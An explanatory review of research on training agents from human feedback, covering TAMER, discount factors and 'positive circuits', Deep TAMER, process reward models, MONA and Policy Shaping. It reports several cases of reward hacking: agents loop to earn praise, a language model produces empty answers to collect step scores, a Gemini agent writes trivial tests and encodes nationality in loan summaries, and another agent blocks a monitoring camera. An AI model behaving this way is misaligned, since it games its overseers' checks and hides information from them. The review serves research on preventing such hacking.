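Human reward is informative but often wrong, while a programmed reward defines the task exactly but may give little information about any single action. In Mountain Car, for instance, every step before the goal receives the same penalty, whether it helps or not. Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways of using both in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. They used each of two already trained predictors of human reward, one from a roughly average trainer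 and one from the best, to guide Sarsa for 500 episodes.

The most effective method left Sarsa's learning rule alone and used the human predictions only when choosing an action:

action = the a with the highest Q(s,a) + weight × Ĥ(s,a)

The weight shrank by 2% after each episode, so about 13% of it remained after 100 episodes. The agent began by doing roughly what the trainer would have praised, then relied increasingly on its own experience. Four of the eight methods beat Sarsa alone in both total reward and final performance. Their final performance was also better than that of the agents that relied only on human reward. Giving Sarsa twice as many episodes generally didn't close the gap in final performance.

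The methods worked best when Sarsa started with low estimates of every action's value. If the estimates start too high, trying an action lowers its estimate, so following the trainer's advice makes the advised actions look worse than untried ones.

In that experiment, the trainers had finished before Sarsa started. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) let the agent learn from human reward and the task's reward at the same time. A trainer joined at the start, or after 20 or 60 episodes, and stayed for ten episodes. The team compared the action-choice method with the more obvious approach of adding predicted human reward to the task's reward.

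Using human reward only to choose actions helped no matter when the trainer joined. Adding human reward to the task's reward helped during training, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and took about 100 episodes to recover. Sarsa had treated predicted praise as part of the task's reward and, because γ was 1 in this task, added up the praise it expected on every later step without discounting. The action-choice method counted only the praise predicted for the next action. This supports TAMER's short-sighted design, which Knox and Stone later tested directly by varying the discount factor. The kitchen agent had also added the two rewards, but its lower γ limited how much distant praise could build up.

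The task's reward also corrected some bad teaching. Some agents that followed human reward alone did well from most starting positions but drove back and forth forever from others. When the action-choice method combined their flawed predictions of human reward with the task's reward, the agents reached the goal in about 100 steps on average, the same as agents with sound predictions. However, the two trainers were co-authors of the paper and knew the task well, so the experiment is better evidence about the algorithm than about how ordinary people would teach it.

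### Deep TAMER: learning from the screen

All of these agents depended on hand-designed features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) removed that requirement for one Atari game, Bowling. The player moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The agent received the two most recent screens in greyscale (51,200 numbers) and chose among four actions about 20 times a second.

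Roughly 1,000 keypresses are far too few to teach a large neural network to interpret a screen, so the team trained most of the network beforehand, without human feedback. Using screens from random play, they trained an encoder to compress the screens into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. They then froze the encoder, so the trainer had to teach only a small network, with roughly 2,000 weights, that predicted human reward from those 100 numbers.

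TAMER updated its weights once per feedback keypress, but Deep TAMER used each keypress many times. It stored every signal with the actions the signal might refer to. It learned from each new signal immediately and from a sample of stored signals every ten time steps. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 steps, so most updates used old feedback.

Deep TAMER also assigned credit differently. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before giving feedback, two to four seconds after the actions that mattered, so Warnell and colleagues spread each signal evenly over a window from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, which covers about 76 actions. This worked better than a shorter delay taken from the original TAMER work. Deep TAMER also moves each prediction towards the trainer's +1 separately, whereas in the Mountain Car example above, only the weighted average of the predictions had to match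 it.

Nine people played two games, practised training an agent for ten minutes and then trained a new one for fifteen. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes. By the end they also passed the score of a professional game tester, and six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. This fits Knox and Stone's earlier argument that people can judge some tasks better than they can perform them.

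Deep TAMER outperformed two deep reinforcement learning methods that learned from the game's score, a method that learned from human demonstrations, and the original TAMER. Several deep reinforcement learning methods of the time scored 35 to 70 out of 270 in Bowling after days of training. In 2020, however, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including Bowling. It used no human feedback but played vastly more than Deep TAMER.

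The comparison between Deep TAMER and the original TAMER is of limited use because the original had to apply a weighted sum to the screen, without the task-specific features that had made it work elsewhere. Deep TAMER also changed the network, the reuse of feedback and the fitting method at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The fifteen minutes of training with human feedback don't include the time spent training the encoder.

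Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling because human training data was difficult to collect, and they said they hoped to try other games. One game is weak evidence for any method, and Bowling suits this one unusually well. Only a few decisions matter on each throw, and the trainer sees the result within seconds. Every throw takes place on the same lane, so random play probably showed the encoder most of what a skilled player would see. In a game with later levels that a beginner never reaches, the encoder would receive unfamiliar screens just as the agent was becoming competent. The team also chose a game that was hard for deep reinforcement learning, which favoured the human-trained agent when the two were compared.

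The experiment shows that an encoder trained without feedback could replace hand-built features. The trainers still judged short, repetitive behaviour whose outcome they could see almost immediately.

### Live feedback without a keypress

Some researchers now want to read a person's judgement from the brain instead of from a keypress. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a headband shines infrared light into the front of the head to detect changes in blood flow. Participants watched or controlled an agent in Flappy Bird, in Lunar Lander, or in a task where a simulated robot arm moves a cube. Each session lasted two to five minutes.

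The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from the recordings whether the agent was performing well or badly. They have not yet used the signals to train an agent. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.50, the classifiers averaged about 0.67 for people whose data they had learned from. For new people, the scores were close to guessing, ranging from 0.44 to 0.54. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training data raised the scores to between 0.52 and 0.57.

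Timing would also be a problem. The blood-flow signal lags by five to seven seconds, long enough for the agent in the original Mountain Car study to take more than 30 actions, whereas a trainer pressing a key was at most four or five actions behind. Participants also described watching Flappy Bird and Lunar Lander as "boring", and Santaniello and colleagues thought that low engagement might have weakened the signal.

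These tasks are more complex than a gridworld, but they are still short simulations with only a few controls, and the experiment relied on that simplicity. To label the recordings, the researchers made competent agents fail on purpose. For a finer measure of error, they compared each action with the choices of ten near-optimal policies. Both steps were possible only because programs could already perform the tasks well.

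## A 30-state gridworld: why agents trained on praise avoided the goal

TAMER agents acted on the next reward alone, and the agent in Sophie's Kitchen discounted later rewards steeply. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), noticed that almost everyone who had trained agents on human reward had made a similar choice, and that nobody had remarked on it. Researchers using programmed rewards rarely set the discount factor, γ, below 0.9. Those using human reward had set it to 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie and for Suay and Chernova's robot, and 0.9 in two other robot projects. A project on controlling a prosthesis had used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps away and had a weight of only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

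Knox and Stone suspected that far-sighted agents would do badly because people are generous with praise. They went back to the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Of these, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and one had given equal amounts of each. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more positive than negative reward.

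Adding a point of praise to every action does no harm to an agent with γ = 0, because it considers only immediate reward and its best action stays the same. But an agent that adds up future praise may find a plan that earns more praise than finishing the task.

### How a loop can be worth more than the goal

If a trainer presses "good" whenever an agent steps towards the goal and does nothing when it steps back, the agent can alternate between the two and earn +1 on every second step, an average of +0.5 per step. Knox and Stone used the term "positive circuit" for a loop like this, which returns the agent to where it began with a net gain in human reward. To remove this one, the trainer would have to punish the backward step at least as strongly as they praise the forward one.

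If the robot stays in the loop for ever, its return is roughly

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

The alternative is to walk to the goal. The shortest route in Knox and Stone's gridworld took 19 steps. If the trainer praises each of them with +1 and the episode then ends, the return is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁸ = (1 − γ¹⁹) / (1 − γ)

The table also gives the value of the same route when the robot returns to the start after reaching the goal and keeps receiving reward.

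| γ | Loop at +0.5 a step | Praised route, then the episode ends | Praised route, then back to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17.4 | 100 |
| 1 | no limit | 19 | no limit |

At γ = 0.9 the route to the goal is worth more than the loop. The two are equal at a γ of about 0.964, and at γ = 0.99 the loop is worth nearly three times as much as the route. At γ = 1 the loop's value has no limit, so it exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal.

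These figures compare the two plans from the start cell, but the goal becomes less attractive as the robot approaches it. One step away, finishing earns only the reward for that last step, while a nearby loop is still worth its full amount. The trainer therefore has to make the last step worth more than about 1.7 at γ = 0.7, 5 at γ = 0.9 or 50 at γ = 0.99. A few extra keypresses would be enough at the two lower values of γ, but hardly anyone would press a key fifty times when the robot reaches the goal.

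The last column shows why the end of the episode matters. If the robot starts again and later praise still counts, it loses no future praise by finishing, and the praised route is worth twice as much as the loop at any γ from 0.7 to 0.99. More generally, adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of every plan equally when a task never ends, so a trainer who gives a lot of praise can teach the same behaviour as one who gives little. If the task can end, the extra amount favours whichever plan lasts longest.

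### Better at earning praise, worse at the task

Knox and Stone first tested this argument with the reward models that the 19 Mountain Car trainers had produced. They froze each model and had new agents learn from it for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps, at 15 discount factors. At γ = 1, agents finished with the worst possible score with all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 they did so with 18. The researchers watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and each was moving in a circuit.

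With all 19 models, the agent also collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents had achieved their objective, but it was the wrong one. They had also reached the goal well at first, for a period that varied by model, before their performance collapsed, so a short test could have missed the problem.

An obvious weakness of this experiment was that the trainers had taught agents with γ = 0 and might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead. So in the gridworld, each trainer worked with an agent that already used the discount factor being tested.

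Knox and Stone recruited these trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to teach a green robot to find water as fast as possible. The robot moved every 0.8 seconds, and a session ended when it reached the goal five times or after 300 steps. After the researchers removed unusable sessions, 42 trainers remained, with seven to ten for each of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1).

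Agents succeeded less often as γ rose. Significantly fewer agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was even clearer. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant. Because the groups were so small, the direction of the trend is better established than its exact shape.

In each group, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that did. This makes sense if the praise gave agents a reason to stay, but would be hard to explain if it only indicated that they were doing well.

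The grid was also small enough for a program to check each trainer's reward model exactly for loops with a positive total, and it found at least one in 35 of the 42. Those 35 agents would never have gone to the goal if they had maximised their return at γ = 1. Punishing more than praising didn't reliably prevent this, since half of the trainers who did so still left a positive loop. Avoiding every such loop is hard for trainers who haven't been told that loops matter.

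Some trainers noticed that something was wrong and changed their behaviour, though usually not enough. At γ = 0, all trainers gave more praise than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The surplus of praise in earlier experiments was therefore partly a result of their short-sighted algorithms.

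A designer could avoid positive circuits by making every reward negative, so that finishing sooner always gives the agent a higher total reward. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is a good one. In a later experiment, they added a black pit closer to the start than the goal was. An agent that receives only punishment does best there by heading for the pit.

### Sending the robot back to the start

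The other remedy was to make the episodic task continuing. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the gridworld experiment with 107 trainers. The trainers saw much the same thing as before, because the robot had always gone back to the start for another attempt. But in its calculations, the agent now treated that return as an ordinary move and counted the reward that came after it.

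Success no longer depended on γ, as long as γ was below 1. The share of agents that reached the goal five times was highest at γ = 0.99, though the differences among the four values below 1 were not significant. Knox and Stone described this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent on live human reward. Agents that received more praise now tended to perform better, as one would expect.

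Agents with γ = 0 did about as well as far-sighted ones, so Knox and Stone tested whether far-sightedness helped the successful agents learn more than the route itself. They started each agent in ten cells off the shortest path, which it might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful agents reached the goal from every one of these cells within 100 steps. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often.

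The researchers then blocked the usual route two cells below the goal. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way round, as did one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and one of 12 with γ = 1. No agent with γ below 0.9 did.

This fits the theory. A short-sighted agent learns which move the trainer likes in each cell, so it has little guidance when it reaches a cell the trainer never commented on or when the approved move leads into a wall. A far-sighted agent can learn that a region of the grid is worth reaching and plan a new way there. The trainer doesn't have to supervise every move, and the agent might find a better route than the trainer had in mind.

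The tests don't fully isolate the effect of the discount factor γ, because agents with different values of γ may also have visited different cells during training. Planning a new route was also unusually easy, because the researchers had given the agent an exact map of where each move led.

### When the agent can't update every cell

The remedy also relied on the grid being small. The program recalculated every cell so often that it made about 4,800 updates per move, counting four actions per cell. No program can do that in a task with a vast number of states. Most practical algorithms concentrate their updates on states close to the agent, on the reasonable assumption that it will need those updates soon.

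Knox and Stone built a version that worked this way, simulating possible 40-step routes from the robot's current cell and updating the values along them. They compared it with the original version on the continuing task, using a γ of 0.99 for both. The mean number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 93 to 272, and the median rose from 70 to 250.

Generous praise was probably the cause again. Every cell's value started at zero. Praise raised the values of cells near the robot while distant cells stayed at zero, so the robot kept returning to cells it had already visited. The trainer couldn't correct this by praising the right moves near the goal, because the robot had to get there first.

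The local version also performed fewer updates per move, with a median of 589. Knox and Stone doubted that this explained much of the difference, because quadrupling the number would have let it search less than one move deeper. Maps of the learned values support their explanation, since many cells far from the robot's path had never been updated.

With local updates, the continuing and episodic versions did about equally well overall. Of the agents that completed a perfect run early on, four of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version, compared with seven of nine in the episodic version. This suggests that agents in the continuing version kept performing well for longer, but the numbers are too small to confirm it.

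The results in Mountain Car were more encouraging, but making the task continuing did not fully solve the problem. When Knox and Stone reran the 19 frozen reward models in a continuing version of the task, agents did better than in the episodic version at every γ of 0.3 or more. At γ = 0.99, they needed about 153 fewer steps per episode. Performance still declined as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

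In the episodic version of the experiment with the pit, at γ = 0.99, agents with local updates reached the goal more reliably than agents that recalculated everything, probably because their weaker planning made them less likely to find the positive circuits. When an objective rewards the wrong behaviour, improving the algorithm that pursues it may make the agent worse at the task.

The problem can arise in a world of any size, because an agent that adds up reward can gain more by repeating a loop with positive total reward than by reaching a goal that ends the reward. But the solution worked well in a world small enough for a computer to keep every value up to date. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications of the time and treated far-sighted learning as a research problem.

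### One reward per answer, or one per step

Language-model developers seem to ignore that recommendation. They usually set γ to 1, according to Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). All 19 Mountain Car models failed at that value, but it works for language models because of when the reward arrives.

A language model writes an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In standard RLHF, every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets the reward model's score for the whole answer. Setting γ to 1 means that score isn't discounted for earlier tokens, so all the tokens count as parts of one action. The language model can't collect smaller rewards along the way or get the score twice by delaying the end. The reward model may still score long answers higher, but padding can't add reward indefinitely because each answer is scored only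 once.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that developers treat each turn of a conversation as a separate task. This amounts to setting γ = 0, so training ignores how an answer affects later turns. They call this choice unexplained, since a reward in a conversation would normally accumulate over many turns. They also argue that it is harmless if raters consider later consequences when they compare answers. TAMER also assumed that trainers took later consequences into account.

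Comparisons between clips of equal length can't rule out positive circuits by themselves, because they leave the reward's zero point undecided. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the same clip still wins. But it also turns a loop that averages −0.5 a step into one that averages +0.5, and an agent that maximizes its total reward would then never finish.

Knox and colleagues tested how much it matters whether an agent treats learned scores as rewards, using 90 small gridworlds and computer-generated preferences. In each of 1,080 runs, one agent chose the action with the highest score, while another treated the same scores as rewards and added them up without discounting. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total score around the best loop predicted which would do better. When that total was positive, the agent that added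 up the scores never finished, which hurt it in tasks that should end. When the total was negative, that agent always finished, even in tasks where continuing would have been better.

The effect was therefore predictable but uncommon, occurring in about 7% of runs. Knox and colleagues could reduce it by extending the comparisons past the end of an episode and counting each further step as worth 0. They suspect this problem is one reason researchers often give every episode the same length, as an influential set of Atari experiments did in 2017.

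Rewarding each step of an answer brings back the incentive more directly. Developers training language models to solve maths problems sometimes use a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution instead of the finished answer. This gives the language model more detailed guidance, much as praise for each move helps a robot. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on people's judgements of whether individual steps were correct, then used it to train Qwen2.5 language models.

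Adding up the scores in the usual way soon ruined the training. In one wrong answer that Cheng and colleagues analysed, the model wrote three preliminary "thinking" steps and then six solution steps. The nine scores still added up to +2.54. The solution steps contributed −0.17, so the model would have scored slightly higher by stopping after the thinking steps. Training made the thinking steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, until the model produced thoughts about the problem without solving it.

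The central mistake here is similar to the one in the gridworld. Each remark about the problem scored well, and because the scores were added up, the model got more credit for making more remarks. Unlike the gridworld agent, the model never returns to the same state, because the text grows with each step. It also had a separate incentive to avoid steps that it might get wrong.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of rewards with the minimum, so a solution is worth only as much as its worst step, and adding good steps can't raise its value. This resembles setting γ to 0 in one respect, since the value of an action can't exceed a single reward.

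Before this training, the model averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding up the step scores led to a collapse after 25 updates, and the average fell to around 30% by update 80. Using the minimum score kept training stable for more than 200 updates, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%. Training only on whether the final answer was correct gave 48.3%, while combining the step scores with correct answers for about a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%.

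The scorer was still unreliable when the team used the minimum. When they trained on step scores alone, the model began reward hacking at around update 270, writing only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rated each step without information about whether more would follow, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when that was the entire answer. Adding the known answers prevented this in the main experiment.

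Another design choice pushed the model towards too few steps. One method of comparing answers to the same problem penalised those with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. A small change in how answers are scored can make a model use too many or too few steps, even when people judged the individual steps correctly.

### Short-sighted training as a safety measure

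Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning because far-sighted agents stayed away from the goal. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the idea because they were concerned instead about agents that earn a high reward through a plan that people wouldn't want if they understood it. *MONA* cites Knox and Stone's 2012 paper as earlier work on short-sighted optimisation of human feedback, and Knox commented on a draft.

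The research targeted multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. People may not recognise such a plan, because each step can look innocent. An ordinary agent can still discover it, because training passes the eventual reward back to the steps that led to it.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what the agent maximises when it chooses an action:

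ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer, either a person or another program, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent gets credit for a preparatory step only if the overseer can see why it is useful. As in TAMER, the agent relies on its evaluator to consider later consequences. This is meant to prevent the agent from benefiting from plans that its overseer doesn't understand.

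Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being correct but didn't check whether they covered the problem properly. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, then bad code that passed them. The MONA agent received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

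In the second environment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it based on the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. In the data, the right answer was to reject English applicants, and the agent described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

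In one run of the loan experiments, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more by mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. This makes it less clear what the approval contributed. The experiment is good evidence that short-sighted training removed the incentive to pass on a hidden message, but weaker evidence of how well approval can guide a model.

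The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole, for a reward of 1. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode continues and the agent can collect the reward twice. As in Knox and Stone's similar problem, finishing as intended stops further reward, so a far-sighted agent gains by preventing the episode from ending.

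With accurate approval, a fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. Agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to block the camera.

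The approval calculation, though, started from a policy that already behaved as intended, which is easy to get on a small grid. In a task where nobody knows a good policy, an overseer has to judge how useful each action is without that reference.

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less total reward because it doesn't maximise it. It also misses good plans that people can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers initially thought the move was a mistake, so an agent that needed their approval might never have learned it.

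MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. A model can also flatter a user in a single answer without a long-term plan, so MONA would not have corrected the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The approval must also come from judging the action without seeing its outcome. This restriction is awkward because checking the outcome is often the easiest way to find out whether a step was useful. In the loan task, the team tried to generate the approval automatically by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and rewarding the summary according to the result. The agent learned to put signals in the summary that influenced the copy, and the hacking returned.

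In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought that monitoring could still catch most reward hacking and that the loss of performance wasn't yet worth accepting. They meant it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up, examined what happens when the approval has to be learned. Heath started from the original team's published data for neural-network agents on a four-by-four grid. In that data, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, which estimated from examples how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack, and used the difference between their estimates as the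 approval.

The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of hacking may just mean that the agent had learned very little. Heath proposes training for as long as the original team did to see whether the intended behaviour recovers or the agent starts blocking the camera again.

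## Pac-Man and Frogger: feedback as a label on actions, and simulated teachers

Praise can trap an agent in a loop only if the agent adds it up as reward. *Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues including Thomaz and Isbell, proposed treating "right" and "wrong" as labels on actions instead. A second "right" for the same action makes the agent more certain that the action is right, but doesn't increase the action's value. The team tested this idea using a program that gave feedback in place of human teachers.

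### From labels to a policy

The team's algorithm, Advise, has one main setting, C, the probability that a label is correct. A flawless teacher has a C of 1, and a teacher who labels at random has a C of 0.5. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a count, Δ, of "right" labels minus "wrong" ones. If any number of actions in a state may be good, the probability that a particular one is good is

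C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With Δ = 0 it is 0.5, so the agent learns nothing when it receives no labels or one of each kind.

The experiments used a stricter version, which assumes that the teacher has a single best action in mind. A "right" for one action then counts against all the others:

weight of action a = C^(Δ of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

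If one of four actions has Δ = 2 and the others have no labels, the labeled action has a weight of 0.64 and the others have 0.04 each. The labeled action's probability is 0.64 / 0.76, or about 0.84. This is lower than 0.94 because each action now starts with a probability of one in four instead of one in two.

The agent also learns from the game's score. It uses a form of Q-learning that keeps a range of plausible values for each action, and it samples from those ranges to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the feedback, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The agent's own estimates in this example are invented.

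| Action | Agent's own estimate | From feedback | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (Δ = 2) | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.084 | 0.64 |
| Left | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.20 |
| Right | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.08 |
| Down | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.08 |

Two labels turn the agent's least favoured action into its most likely one. At C = 0.55, the same two labels would raise "up" only from 0.10 to 0.14, and the teacher would need a surplus of 14 labels to have the same effect. Still, for any C above 0.5, enough labels will identify the right action if the teacher's errors are independent of one another.

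### Two small games and a teacher that knew the answers

The Pac-Man board was a 5-by-5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. Both games gave 500 points for winning and took away 500 for losing and 1 for each time step. Each pellet in Pac-Man was worth 10 points.

The researchers built the simulated teacher by hand-labelling the best action in every state. Where several actions were equally good, they added a penalty of 10 to all but one, so that each state had a single best action, as the algorithm assumed. They could then vary how often the teacher gave feedback (the likelihood, L) and how often that feedback was correct (C).

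They compared Advise with three other ways of using the same labels. Action biasing, which had worked best for Knox and Stone in Mountain Car, turns each label into a reward that affects only the choice of action. Control sharing sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone. Reward shaping adds the feedback to the game's own reward. The scores below are averages of 500 runs. They give the total reward over 300 games relative to an agent without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible, so a negative score means the agent earned less with feedback than without it.

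| Pac-Man / Frogger | Constant, correct (L = 1, C = 1) | Inconsistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Rare (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

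Advise had the best average in six of the eight comparisons. With inconsistent feedback, it did about as well as an agent learning without feedback, which is reasonable when the labels are barely better than chance. In Pac-Man, the other three methods did worse with the same labels than an agent learning without feedback.

The comparison somewhat favoured Advise because it received the true value of C, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and then kept those settings. To check how much this mattered for action biasing, they tried larger rewards per label. In Pac-Man, a large reward helped with moderate feedback but did serious harm with inconsistent feedback, so no single setting suited both. Advise was less sensitive to a wrong setting. When the true C was 0.8, assuming 0.55 lost most of the benefit and assuming 1 sped up learning, although the researchers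 warned that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

Reward shaping also caused loops like those in the 30-state gridworld. The Frogger agent could loop forever when feedback was rare or inconsistent and each label was worth more than 1 point. The Pac-Man agent moved back and forth between two cells until the ghost came close enough to drive it away.

In the published NIPS reviews of *Policy Shaping*, one reviewer objected that counting labels still turns them into values. Griffith and colleagues replied that Δ is a value only in the sense that it determines a probability, and that it never mixes with the agent's estimates of future reward. The reply seems right on the point that matters, since an agent can't collect Δ again by repeating a loop of actions.

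Another reviewer worried that people may be systematically inconsistent. A trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and then only for pulling it. Advise would treat this change of standard as error. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early feedback would still guide exploration and that the agent's own learning would take over later. That may be true when the game has a score to learn from, but the experiments with a simulated teacher couldn't test it because the teacher's standards never changed.

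### People against the simulated teacher

Two years later, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues used 26 volunteers as teachers. They expected the volunteers to be useful but worse than a simulated teacher. The volunteers watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond. The simulated teacher judged the same moves by comparing them with one policy that always won.

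The researchers then gave each set of labels to a new agent, with C set to 0.7, and let it play 1,000 games. Every agent eventually learned to play well, so the researchers compared average scores over all of training.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
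| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People's labels improved the score twice as much as the simulated teacher's on the first board, and more than three times as much on the second. Cederborg and colleagues attribute this to the simulated teacher's reliance on one winning strategy. It labeled moves from other winning strategies as bad, whereas people accepted several good strategies.

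Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found the same thing in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, with ten people, a 5-by-5 Pac-Man board and different algorithms. Their simulated teacher seldom advised moving towards the ghost, but people sometimes advised it to reach food sooner.

These results show that a teacher can be right by its own standard and still give poor feedback. Griffith and colleagues hadn't met this problem because they had changed the game's rewards until only one answer was correct. The results don't show that people are better teachers than any program could be, since a program that worked out the value of every move could have approved all the good ones.

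The volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of moves, so Cederborg and colleagues also studied what silence meant. After the first round, they told half the volunteers that silence would count as approval and the other half that it would count as criticism. Everyone then judged the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new. Telling people that silence meant "good" removed most or all of their advantage over the simulated teacher. That group was told to press the "correct" key only for moves they were sure were the best, so they probably withheld many useful labels. Tiredness is a less likely cause, because the other group's results hardly changed.

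The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence, using the labels from the first round. Counting it as "good" improved learning, even for people who had been told that it would mean "bad". The experimenters had played the games in the videos themselves, so most moves were better than random, and an agent told that every move was good did better than one told that every move was bad. The improvement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people stay silent when they are satisfied, as Cobot's users often did. Counting silence as approval might fail with a learner that plays badly.

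### When states stop recurring

Advise keeps its counts in a table, so a label helps only when the agent returns to the same state. The small Pac-Man board has at most 25 × 25 × 4 × 4 = 10,000 states, based on Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and the remaining pellets.

Griffith and colleagues also tried a larger Frogger board of 6 by 6 cells with four cars, in which they identified 33,360 states. Advise still helped, while the other methods had almost no effect because their settings made the influence of feedback fade too early in the longer training. The larger board required more feedback but no change to C. The simulated teacher commented on half of all actions over 50,000 games, which comes to 250,000 labels even at ten moves a game.

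No volunteer could supply that many labels. Yu and colleagues tested only the small Pac-Man board with people, because one training run on it took a person 1 to 1.5 hours and a larger board took about 11 times as long. They also tried Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the state varies continuously. Human feedback gave only a slight improvement over learning alone in that task.

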